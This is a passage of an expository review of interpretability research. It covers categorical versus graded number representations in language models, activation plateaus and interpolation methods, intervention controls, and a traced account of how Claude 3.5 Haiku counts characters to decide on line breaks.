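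| Boundary | Does the length of the written form change there? | Familiar category boundary? | Advantage of the mixed template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| 100 | Yes | Yes | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| 15 | No | No | Below zero in all six |
| 150 | No | No | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| About 22 °C | No | Yes | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| 43 °C | No | No | −0.065 to −0.054 |
| Invented words in a stated order | No | No | 0.004 to 0.017 |
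| Invented words without an order | No | No | −0.023 to 0.004 |

The mixed template's extra distance improved the fit at the boundary of 10 but worsened it at 15, so the improvement wasn't automatic. In a separate regression, whether a pair crossed the boundary explained 5–27% of the variation in distance beyond what the logarithmic difference explained.

The layout of these states resembles a continuous scale with one long step, from 9 to 10. That step was between 1.42 times (in Microsoft's Phi) and 2.29 times (in Mistral) as long as the average of the other steps, compared with 1.05 times on a purely logarithmic scale from 4 to 20. The states hold much more than the number of digits, because otherwise the other steps would have no length.

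That long step may not run along the direction for size. In each model, the main direction in which neighbouring states varied turned by 82 to 90 degrees at the boundary. A separate "two digits" feature, at right angles to the direction for size, would produce such a turn. It could also explain why a constant extra distance fitted better than a proportional stretch in five of the six models. Cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance between states of length 1, so a feature at right angles adds the same amount to every pair that crosses the boundary. In that case the network has added a second property to the numbers on one side of the boundary, rather than stretching the number line near 10.

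The invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", stood for positions 1 to 17. When the prompt gave their order, the models' hidden states followed it, and in Phi the correlation with the continuous template reached 0.97. The mixed template still had a slight advantage over the continuous one when its boundary was placed at an arbitrary position. Cacioli interprets this as a weak trace of category structure, but nothing in the words marked a boundary there, so it may only show how large an advantage can arise without one. By that standard, Phi's advantage of 0.087 at the boundary of 10 is convincing, while Llama's 0.023 is only about twice its advantage for the ordered words.

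Cacioli treats the result for "hot" and "cold" as a clear negative, but a weaker effect is still possible. In four of the six models, the mixed template did less badly at 22 °C than at 43 °C, where there is no familiar category boundary (−0.009 and −0.063 in Qwen). The states could be slightly stretched near 22 °C, by less than the template assumes, or the difference could arise because the two boundaries divide the temperature range differently.

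### Answers beside distances

Only Gemma and Qwen put a boundary near 10 when asked to label the numbers, although all six models had the longer step in their hidden states. The steepness of a model's labelling curve had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the strength of its internal boundary, but with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so we can conclude little from this. The individual cases are better evidence. Phi had a flat labelling curve, yet it showed the largest advantage for the mixed template at the boundary of 10.

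The classical comparison between labelling and discrimination was impossible, because four of the models compared numbers almost perfectly, and Phi and a version of Llama without instruction training performed at chance. Cacioli therefore left the hypotheses about discrimination accuracy untested, following rules set before the experiment.

Instead, Cacioli measured confidence by the gap between the logits of the two answers. In five of the six models, confidence was higher for pairs that crossed the boundary than for pairs within a category that had the same logarithmic difference. In Llama, for example, the average gap was 8.39 across the boundary and 7.77 within a category. The difference was significant for pairs that were far apart but not for the closest pairs, where categorical perception should matter most. Number length is also a simpler explanation, because a two-digit number is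 always larger than a one-digit number, and a model can use this as a second clue whenever a pair crosses the boundary.

### Changing activations along the category direction

To test whether the model used the category, Cacioli shifted Llama's activations by four different amounts along the direction that the digit probe had learned. At layer 5, the largest shift changed the logit gap by 0.621, while shifts in random directions changed it by an average of 0.009. At layer 16, where the distances showed a clearer boundary, the change was only 0.018. Shifting along the probe's direction raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it by 0.242 at layer 8.

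Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest category structure are not the ones that drive the model's behaviour. But the experiment may not have isolated the category. As a check on the direction, Cacioli reports that the main axis of variation among the states had an average correlation of 0.83 with the one-digit and two-digit categories. An axis that put the numbers from 4 to 20 in order, with nothing special at 10, would also have a rank correlation of 0.83 with those categories. The check therefore can't distinguish a direction for "two digits" from one for "larger".

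The magnitude study gives another reason for this doubt. In that study, shifting activations in the same Llama model along a direction for size produced a similar pattern. The effect on the answer was 4.1 times that of random directions at layer 5 and 1.2 times at layer 23. If the two directions largely coincide, the second experiment repeats the first and adds no separate finding about categories.

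Effects may be weak in later layers because the model has already moved the information elsewhere, as in Huang and Chang's counting network, or because it uses size in a way that a shift along one straight line doesn't affect. The contrast between layers was less clear in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random directions at the earlier layer and 2.3 times at the later one.

### A break in the input

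The step from 9 to 10 adds a character to the written number, so the model's input already has a break in it. In a speech continuum, by contrast, every step changes the sound by a similar amount. The digit series is more like a continuum in which every sound from the fifth step onwards includes a click. Listeners would easily tell the sounds with a click from those without one, but this wouldn't be evidence of phoneme categories.

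Cacioli largely accepts this, and calls the effect "structural" because it comes from the form of the input rather than a learned category. Cacioli also links the long step to Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's prediction that category learning makes a network most sensitive at a boundary. But a break in the input could make the step longer without category learning, so the result doesn't test that prediction.

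Token count alone doesn't explain the break. Four of the models use different numbers of tokens for 9 and 10, but Llama uses a single token for each and still showed the longer step. Llama could have learned how its tokens are spelled from how they are used, and tracking length is useful to a model, for instance in choosing where to end a line of text.

Similarity in spelling may explain more of the pattern than digit count does. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) found that language models blend the numerical distance between two numbers with their similarity as strings of characters. A common measure of string distance counts the single-character changes, additions and deletions needed to turn one string into another. Going from 8 to 9 takes one such edit, 9 to 10 takes two, and 99 to 100 takes three, which fits the much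 larger effect at 100. Going from 14 to 15 takes one edit, but 149 to 150 takes two. Cacioli suspects that the small positive values at 150 are leakage from the boundary at 100, but the change in the tens digit could also produce them.

Several tests could separate spelling from category. A researcher could write the numbers as "08", "09", "10" and "11", which keeps the length constant, or as words. Cacioli planned to test number words in the magnitude study but left this for later. A researcher could also test a boundary at 20, where the tens digit changes but the number of digits doesn't. A sharp category with no change in spelling would be a better test than "hot" and "cold". For example, a researcher could teach a model an arbitrary cutoff at 15 and compare the distances before and after.

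### Logarithmic spacing and rival accounts

The evidence is stronger for the smooth part of the layout than for the boundary. In the magnitude study, at the best layers of Llama, logarithmic differences explained 83–88% of the variation in distances between numbers, compared with 14–32% for ordinary differences. Cacioli also separated the effect of size from that of digit count, and found that size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55–63% of the variation and the number of digits for 8–15%.

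Models with similar layouts behaved differently. Cacioli made comparison harder by asking about pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% bigger to 89% when it was three times as big. Its estimated discrimination threshold was a 20% difference, with a margin of error from 4% to 36%. Qwen's estimate was 18%, and Mistral's was 53%. Mistral's accuracy also depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio, contrary to what a logarithmic scale predicts.

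Some of the failures are weak evidence that the models can't compare sizes. On plain digits, Mistral scored 50% with one kind of prompt, but both Mistral and Llama scored above 97% with the prompts used in one of the intervention experiments. The failures on durations and distances are also weak evidence, because those questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", and the hidden states for equal amounts in different units lay far apart. The models may have been unable to convert the units rather than to compare the amounts. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in single units if this happened, but didn't.

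Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than as values on a number line. Part of their evidence is that the models' wrong answers to addition problems were scattered, whereas a model adding values on a number line with some noise should usually miss by a little. In their account, each digit has a position on a circle, so 9 is next to 0. Going from 18 to 19 moves one place on the units circle, while going from 19 to 20 moves one place on both the units and tens circles. If the circles are the same size, the second step is about 1.4 times as long. The account therefore predicts a longer step at every multiple of ten.

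A related account uses waves. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, describe number representations as combinations of sine waves with different frequencies. Suppose wave i has size aᵢ and frequency fᵢ, and contributes the two activations aᵢcos(fᵢn) and aᵢsin(fᵢn) to the state for the number n. The squared distance between the states for m and n is then

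2 Σ aᵢ²(1 − cos(fᵢ(m − n)))

This distance depends only on the difference m − n, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 101 and 102. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 2 would be about 70 times as far apart as 101 and 102.

Štefánik and colleagues tested the idea with a probe whose weights have to follow sine waves. The waves determine the weights for every number from 0 to 999, so the probe can learn to recognise numbers it has never seen, which an ordinary classifier with a separate set of weights for each number can't do. They trained the probe on some numbers in everyday sentences and tested it on others. It identified the exact number more than 80% of the time in most layers of six models, and did worst in the first and last layers. In most of the middle layers of the model they examined most closely, a probe trained on one layer also worked on the others. Because the probe worked on unseen numbers,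 this is much stronger evidence than a perfect fit to 26 values.

The conclusion can depend on the choice of probe. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe built around waves decoded numbers almost perfectly from the models' input layer, and concludes that earlier work had strongly underestimated how precisely models represent numbers. One model, OLMo 2 32B, didn't fit the pattern. The probe's training data also matter. When Štefánik and colleagues trained the probe on artificial arithmetic prompts, it worked poorly on everyday sentences.

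The logarithmic and wave accounts can both be true of the same states. A large component could follow the logarithm of a number and largely determine the distances between states, while much smaller waves encode the number's exact value. Cacioli's design was poorly suited to finding the waves. All but one of the 16 numbers above 10 end in zero, so a wave that repeats every ten numbers would be at the same point for nearly all of them. Cacioli also planned to look for waves only if the other templates fitted badly, which never happened.

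The way a number is written also affects which direction a probe finds. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of numbers written normally, as in 580, or in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on both notations explained more than 99.8% of the variation. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals explained 56% when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on ordinary numerals. So there is a direction that works for both notations, but a probe trained on one notation tends to find a different direction that works well only for that notation.

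Their comparison task, when it mixes notations, also avoids the ceiling that blocked Cacioli's discrimination test. The small models they studied made no errors when both numbers had the same notation. With mixed notation and a single worked example, the models scored between 50% and 70%, while probes for the correct answer scored between 94% and 99%. Two of the models almost always named the second number. After training on the task, the seven models averaged 92%, which still leaves enough errors to measure. A researcher could use mixed-notation pairs to run the classical test, comparing accuracy on pairs that have the same ratio but fall on the same side or opposite sides of 1,000, and repeating the comparison at a control position such as 1,500.

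## Moving internal activations in small steps

Probes and distance measurements show how hidden states are arranged, but not how the rest of the network responds to them. To test this, a researcher can build a series of hidden states, insert them into the network one at a time, and measure how the output changes.

The usual method starts with two prompts and records their activations, A and B, at the same layer and position. The researcher then runs the first prompt again, replacing A with

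A + a(B − A)

where a rises from 0 to 1 in small steps. At a = 0 nothing changes, and at a = 0.5 the inserted point is halfway between the two activations. A graph then shows how far the output has moved at each step.

When the input x changes gradually, we observe only r(h(x)), where h(x) is the hidden state and r is the readout, so a jump in the output could come from either function. If we instead interpolate between two hidden states in equal steps, any unevenness in the output comes from r.

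### Plateau, jump, plateau

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated real activations from an early layer of a small language model in random directions. The model's next-word probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a bell curve had no such flat area, called an activation plateau, around them.

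Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gave the first systematic account, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They interpolated in 50 steps between activations at the last token, just after the first layer, and measured

d(a) = ‖F(A + a(B − A)) − F(A)‖

where F gives the final hidden state that results from an inserted activation. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve run from 0 to 1. Since they measured the output before the logits, neither softmax nor greedy decoding can explain the shape of the curves.

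Janiak and colleagues moved the activations of the smallest Qwen2 model in small steps from those for one prompt to those for another. For three dissimilar pairs, including "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar pairs, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. They conclude that activations fall into stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that similar prompts probably share a region.

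A straight line alone doesn't show this, because dividing by d(1) hides the size of the total change. The line could come from a tiny drift within one region or from a large, steady change. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the jumps.

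The regions may follow individual tokens more than meaning. In the smallest Qwen2 model, pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 (a straight line has a slope of 1) consistently ended in the same token, while pairs whose slope exceeded 10 ended in different tokens. One low-slope pair ended in "Jockey to the" and "barely paid the", which share little except "the". After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there.

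Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. Its experiments rotated activations in chosen directions instead of interpolating between prompts, so the earlier Gemma result may depend on the method or the version of Gemma.

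### How layers build a plateau

In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, froze the output of either attention or the MLPs while interpolating activations in GPT-2 Large. Freezing attention had little effect, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also became flatter, and the jumps sharper, with each additional layer between the insertion and the measurement.

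For example, suppose each layer moves a point at position t, between 0 and 1, to 3t² − 2t³.

| Layers passed | Starts at 0.3 | Starts at 0.4 | Starts at 0.6 | Starts at 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.284 | 0.716 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.101 | 0.899 | 0.995 |

One layer bends the line only slightly, but four layers produce two plateaus and a jump. Different starting points always end at different positions, so no layer erases the differences between them. A plateau therefore shows that the later layers have compressed the differences between activations, which may still be there.

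One explanation for plateaus is noise suppression. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions for different features then overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. Theoretical work predicts that a network computing this way must suppress the noise while staying sensitive to real features.

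Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction by measuring how far they had to rotate an activation before the output left its plateau. They used directions for features such as gender, obtained from matched prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and mixtures of two such directions. They summarised the result with an exponent p. If p is 2, the network is no more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures. If p is higher, leaving the plateau takes a larger rotation along a mixture than along a pure direction.

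The median p was 2.30 for the matched-prompt directions and about 2 for random ones. If two directions are equally sensitive, the formula implies that an equal mixture of them must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. At p = 2.3, that is only about 5% further. The real effect could be larger, because errors in the estimated feature directions would move p closer to 2.

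They acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes, such as general robustness to small changes, or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where real ones lie. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports something like the second of these. When its experiments moved hidden states off their usual path through the layers, the states tended to return towards it, especially after changes in the middle layers.

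*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) found little support for one possible interpretation of this, which is that each category has a stable resting point, or attractor, that draws in nearby states. Of 111 candidate resting directions in four models, only 9 were attractors and 91 were saddles, which draw states in along some directions and push them away along others.

### Points that no input produces

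A jump shows that the later layers treat a range of activations alike, but not that activations from real inputs form groups, because real inputs may never produce the inserted points. For instance, no English word lies halfway between "very" and "in". With temperatures, real activations might be spread evenly along the whole line, including where the output jumps.

Moving in equal steps along a straight line can itself produce a jump if the real activations lie on a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and the readout chooses the day whose direction from the centre is closest. Along the circle from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday each take up a third of the path. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where the direction from the centre changes quickly, so Tuesday and Wednesday take up only 14% of the path each,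 while Monday and Thursday take up 36% each.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the hidden states for each correct answer, and fitted a curve through the averages. When they moved the hidden state along a straight line between two days, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. Moving the hidden state along the curve took the model through the days in order.

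The results were similar for months, letters and ages. The same model can therefore seem to have abrupt categories or a smooth continuum, depending on the path along which its activations are moved. However, the curve is fitted through a few averages, so some points on it between neighbouring days may also be activations that no input produces.

An unnatural point can also change the output in subtler ways. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) moved a model's prediction from a bell curve centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. The prediction became much too wide by the time it reached 500 on the straight path, but kept roughly the right width on a path through the natural activations.

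In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) interpolated between the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 whether the result was red, its answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no", so interpolation doesn't always produce a visible jump. When they prompted the model for the most common colour, it answered "green" for some of the vectors in between, though it didn't give that answer for either word on its own. We may therefore learn little about how a model handles two real inputs from an answer that appears only between them.

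An intervention may also give the expected answer through a route the model never normally uses. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network in which inputs from class A activate one of two units. They took a state from class B and added the average difference between the classes. The answer changed to A as expected, but both of the usual units stayed inactive, and the change came from a third unit that no natural input activates.

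Checking that the inserted activation looks natural may not reveal this problem. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes like this one in four language models and made about 1.4 million interventions. On a pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations were worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted route. A better test was to force later units back into the ranges they had in natural runs with the same answer and check whether the effect disappeared. This worked well unless every unit in the hidden route stayed within its usual range.

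In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units operating outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when Liu and Chen used a search method and prevented it from using the direction the model normally uses. The problem may therefore be rare for simple interventions but serious when an algorithm searches for any change that works.

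### Doses and controls

A researcher can add a chosen direction v to a hidden state h at increasing strengths s, giving h + sv, instead of interpolating between two activations. The graph of output against strength is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology.

An S-shaped dose-response curve is weak evidence for categories, because softmax alone can produce that shape. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) develops a theory of such curves, and *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes one of that paper's results as an S-shaped response in a simplified model. Plotting logits removes the contribution of softmax. If a plateau and jump remain, they must come from the layers between the intervention and the logits.

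A researcher can learn more by asking several questions than by plotting the curve for one. Suppose she pushes the state for 10 °C towards the state for 40 °C, and at each dose asks whether the water is above 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 °C. If the direction changes a graded temperature, the answers should change to "yes" one after another, starting with 15. If it flips a single hot/cold switch, the answers should all change at the same dose, or some shouldn't change at all.

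A large enough push in almost any direction changes the output, so researchers also need to test pushes of the same size in random directions for comparison. Cacioli used ten random directions when testing the digit-category direction. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little, which may be enough to make its effect weak.

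Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore added a stricter control. They averaged the differences within 30 random pairs of real activations to get directions that were typical of the model's activations but had no shared meaning. The choice of control can change a conclusion. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that a push towards another real activation affected the output more than a random push. Lee and Heimersheim then developed a better random baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), and Heimersheim now thinks baseline effects may largely explain the earlier difference.

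Even a strict random control can't tell a direction for "hot" from one for "higher temperature".

### Swapping real activations

A stronger design uses activations from real inputs along a continuum. The researcher first puts each temperature into many sentences and checks whether the hidden states are evenly spaced, whether there is a gap, and whether a probe can predict unseen temperatures within a category. The researcher then replaces the hidden state for one temperature with the state for another in an otherwise identical sentence. Finally, the researcher asks the model for the label and for the answer to a finer question, such as whether the water is above 15 °C.

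Replacing the whole state is safer than replacing part of it. Grant and colleagues prove that taking one coordinate from each of two real states can produce a point outside the natural range. In a circular cloud of states, for example, the new point can be 1.41 times as far from the centre as the edge.

Suppose the sentence gives the water temperature as 5 °C, and the model normally switches from "cold" to "hot" at 25 °C. The table lists the conclusions that different results would support.

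| Real activations at this layer | Insert the state for 20 °C: "Is it above 15 °C?" | Insert the state for 35 °C: "Cold or hot?" | Hypothesis supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spaced | Changes to "yes" | Changes to "hot" | A graded value, divided by the readout |
| In a line, with longer steps near 25 °C | Changes to "yes" | Changes to "hot" | A graded value with stretched spacing |
| Two groups, with order inside each | Changes to "yes" | Changes to "hot" | Clusters with detail that the model uses |
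| Two groups, with order inside each | Stays "no" | Changes to "hot" | The model uses the category here, but not the detail |
| Two points | Stays "no" | Changes to "hot" | Category only at this layer |
| Any arrangement with detail | Changes to "yes" | Stays "cold" | The model gets the value here and the label elsewhere |
| Any arrangement | Stays "no" | Stays "cold" | The model doesn't rely on this state for either answer |

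Distinguishing the rows requires both measurements. The first three rows have the same answers and differ only in the positions of the real activations, while the third and fourth have the same positions and differ only on the finer question.

Asking the finer question also reveals what Grant and colleagues call a behaviourally binary subspace, where activations take graded values but later layers respond only to whether each value is positive or negative. Swapping 5 and 20 °C would then change the hidden state without changing any answer that depends on it.

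Tasks with several possible answers can show which value the model took from the inserted activation, as well as whether its answer changed. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026), a small model tracks the largest number so far in a sequence. The experiment replaces a new maximum with a smaller decoy, then restores part of the original number's activation. The model's next answer could be the original number, the decoy or the previous maximum, and each would point to a different effect.

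Swaps can also reveal a continuum where the task suggests categories. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) swapped number representations between runs of small networks trained on whole numbers. The success rate of the swaps varied fairly smoothly with the numbers involved, which suggests that the networks represented them in a partly graded way.

A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the states of later words in the prompt may already contain the original temperature, copied from a lower layer. The model then has two conflicting temperatures and may use the original. One remedy is to replace the later words' states at that layer with their averages over all temperatures, so that only the inserted state identifies a particular temperature. But these averages may be states that no input produces, so the researcher should first check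 that the model still answers correctly with them in place when the inserted temperature matches the one in the sentence.

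## A traced case: how a language model decides when to break a line

Changing activations is most informative when researchers know which quantity to look for and roughly where the model computes it. Line breaking in fixed-width text, such as source code, old emails and scanned court rulings, is an unusually clear case. After each word, a model continuing such text has to choose between writing the next word and starting a new line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, makes this choice.

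One of their prompts has a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, and the obvious next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, this word would take the line to 51 characters, one over the limit, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes it on the same line.

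The prompt doesn't state the line-length limit, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The model also receives the text as numbered tokens, which don't show how many letters they contain. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapping it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave line breaks a high probability in the right places.

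### From word lengths to a line break

The model first has to count. It does this with attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at every earlier one, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

Some heads in the first layer attend to the previous line break while a line is short, then spread their attention over recent tokens as the line grows. The attention that remains on the line break gives a rough count of tokens. The heads convert this count into characters, at about four per token, and adjust the result if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. One head's output indicates 5 to 20 characters while it attends to the line break and about 40 once it has stopped. Together, five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the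 character count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

The model then compares the count with the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens. A simplified version shows how an attention head can do this. Place the counts and widths around a circle, with count i at angle αi and width k at angle αk. If the head rotates the counts by αm, the match between query and key is

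cos(α(k − i − m))

The match is largest when k − i = m, so the head responds most strongly when m characters remain. If the counts and widths lay on straight lines through zero instead, the match would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the line is about to end.

Haiku's "boundary heads" do something similar with more complicated curves. One such head raised the cosine similarity between the vectors for matching counts and widths from about 0.25 to almost 1, with the best match where the width was slightly larger than the count. Distinguishing 5 remaining characters from 17 takes several heads with different offsets. Their combined output forms a curve with the possible amounts of remaining space evenly spaced along it, so this stage has no unusually large jump where a line runs out of room.

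Finally, the model combines the remaining space, r, with the length of the next word, n. About 90% of the way through the network, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose the hidden state contains ru + nv, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its dot product with u − v is then

r − n

The word fits if r minus the word's length, including its space, is zero or more. In the example r is 8, so "tin" (4 characters with its space) gives 4 and "aluminum" (9) gives −1. A flat boundary through the space of hidden states can therefore separate "continue" from "break". When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a random position that needed a line break above a random one that didn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word.

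The later layers contain something close to a category. Gurnee and colleagues found "break predictor" features that activate only when the likely next word is too long for the remaining space, and others that suppress a line break when the word just fits. The model computes these features from two graded quantities. A researcher who looked only at the late layers might conclude that the model represents "fits" and "doesn't fit", and miss the count in the early layers.

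### How strong is the evidence for a graded count?

A linear probe on the hidden states after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variation among them. A separate set of probes, which chose among the 150 possible counts, had a typical error of 5 characters.

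The probe results are weaker evidence for a continuum than they look. Suppose the model sorted the 150 counts into ten groups of 15 and kept no other information. If all counts were equally common, a probe that always predicted the middle of the group would have a typical error of 4.3 characters and an R² of 0.99, both slightly better than the probe results for Haiku.

The way the model uses the count is better evidence. The cutoff for fitting a word on the line depends on the word and the line width. With a limit of 50 characters, "aluminum" fits after 41 characters but not after 42, while "tin" fits after 46 but not after 47. The count forms in the first two layers, probably before the model has chosen the next word, so the model can't easily tailor a category to that word in advance. To place line breaks accurately, it needs much finer information than ten groups would provide.

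With an error of 5 characters, the model would still be close to guessing when a word overflows the line by one character. The count becomes more accurate over the next few layers, which may explain why the model does better than that. In the aluminum example it correctly chose the line break, but gave it a probability of only 0.79.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by removing the main count directions from one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt by replacing the hidden state h with

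h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average state for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for some other count c. They made this change at the last two words, in three neighbouring layers. Changing the count changed whether the model started a new line, even when they altered only the six count directions. Similar substitutions of the remaining space, in just two directions, also controlled the decision.

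These substitutions follow the curve of averages instead of cutting straight across it, so they are less likely to produce unnatural states. They show that the decision depends on the count directions, but a large change in c could move the state either from one category to another or along a continuum. Changing c by one or two characters would be a stricter test of which occurs.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the decision by editing the prompt rather than the activations. In files that record changes to code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where a new count might begin. When they inserted these symbols into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, some counting heads attended to the symbols as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. They tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that caused serious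 disruption were related to code.

### Ten features along one curve

Researchers often describe hidden states using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each state from a small selection of directions, called features. Since most features are inactive in any given state, a researcher can summarise the state by listing the active ones. Gurnee and colleagues used a related method with 10 million features.

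Ten of these features responded to the character count, each over a limited range. Two were active on the word "called" in the aluminum prompt. One seemed to respond to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65, although the count at that word was 42. Someone who read only the list of active features could easily conclude that the model sorts positions into categories such as "near the middle of a line".

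The strengths of the features carry the missing detail. For example, one feature might be strongest at 40 characters and the next at 50. Between those points, the first feature's strength would fall as a cosine while the second's rose as a sine.

| Count | Strength of the "40" feature | Strength of the "50" feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 45 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 48 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

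The same two features are active in every row, but their relative strengths give the exact count. Researchers say such features "tile" the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the hidden states from only the ten count features, the averages of the rebuilt states closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. Features for higher counts also covered wider ranges, much as people and animals represent larger numbers less precisely.

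The method tends to produce this division. It sets weak feature activity to exactly zero, so features switch on and off at particular points even when the underlying quantity changes smoothly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on points from a plain circle, which has no categories, could slightly reduce their training loss by tiling the circle with more features.

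A larger dictionary might therefore divide a curve more finely without revealing any new categories. For Haiku's character count, though, dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line provides a natural anchor. Some features did split by line width. Three covered roughly the same counts, but one responded at all widths, another responded more strongly on wide lines, and the third responded more strongly close to the limit.

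*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports tiling for other quantities in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder, and all tended to spread each curve over more features than it needed. Some features for years responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others tracked the decade. The average activations for different temperatures lay on a smooth curve, and when the researchers moved activations between these averages, the model's descriptions of temperature changed smoothly. This is further evidence against a simple hot/cold switch, at least in that model.

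### Telling a tiled curve from clusters

Averages can change smoothly even when individual hidden states form clusters. Suppose every token activates exactly one of the ten count features, and near the border between two features' ranges, noise determines which one. At a count of 45, half the tokens might activate the lower feature and half the higher one. The average strength of each feature would then rise and fall gradually, and the average hidden state would move gradually from one cluster to the next, even if no individual state lay between them.

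Researchers can distinguish these cases by looking at individual tokens. In Haiku, several count features were often active at once with different strengths, as on "called". This favours a curve. A stronger test would take only tokens with the same active features and check whether the strengths of those features predict the count. Researchers could also plot how many individual states fall along each part of the curve and look for gaps.

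A curve through the averages may be misleading for weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that activations for weekdays form seven clusters around a ring, with empty space between them. Changing the surrounding text shifted the activations but didn't move them around the ring. If that is right, real inputs don't produce the points between neighbouring days on the curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted.

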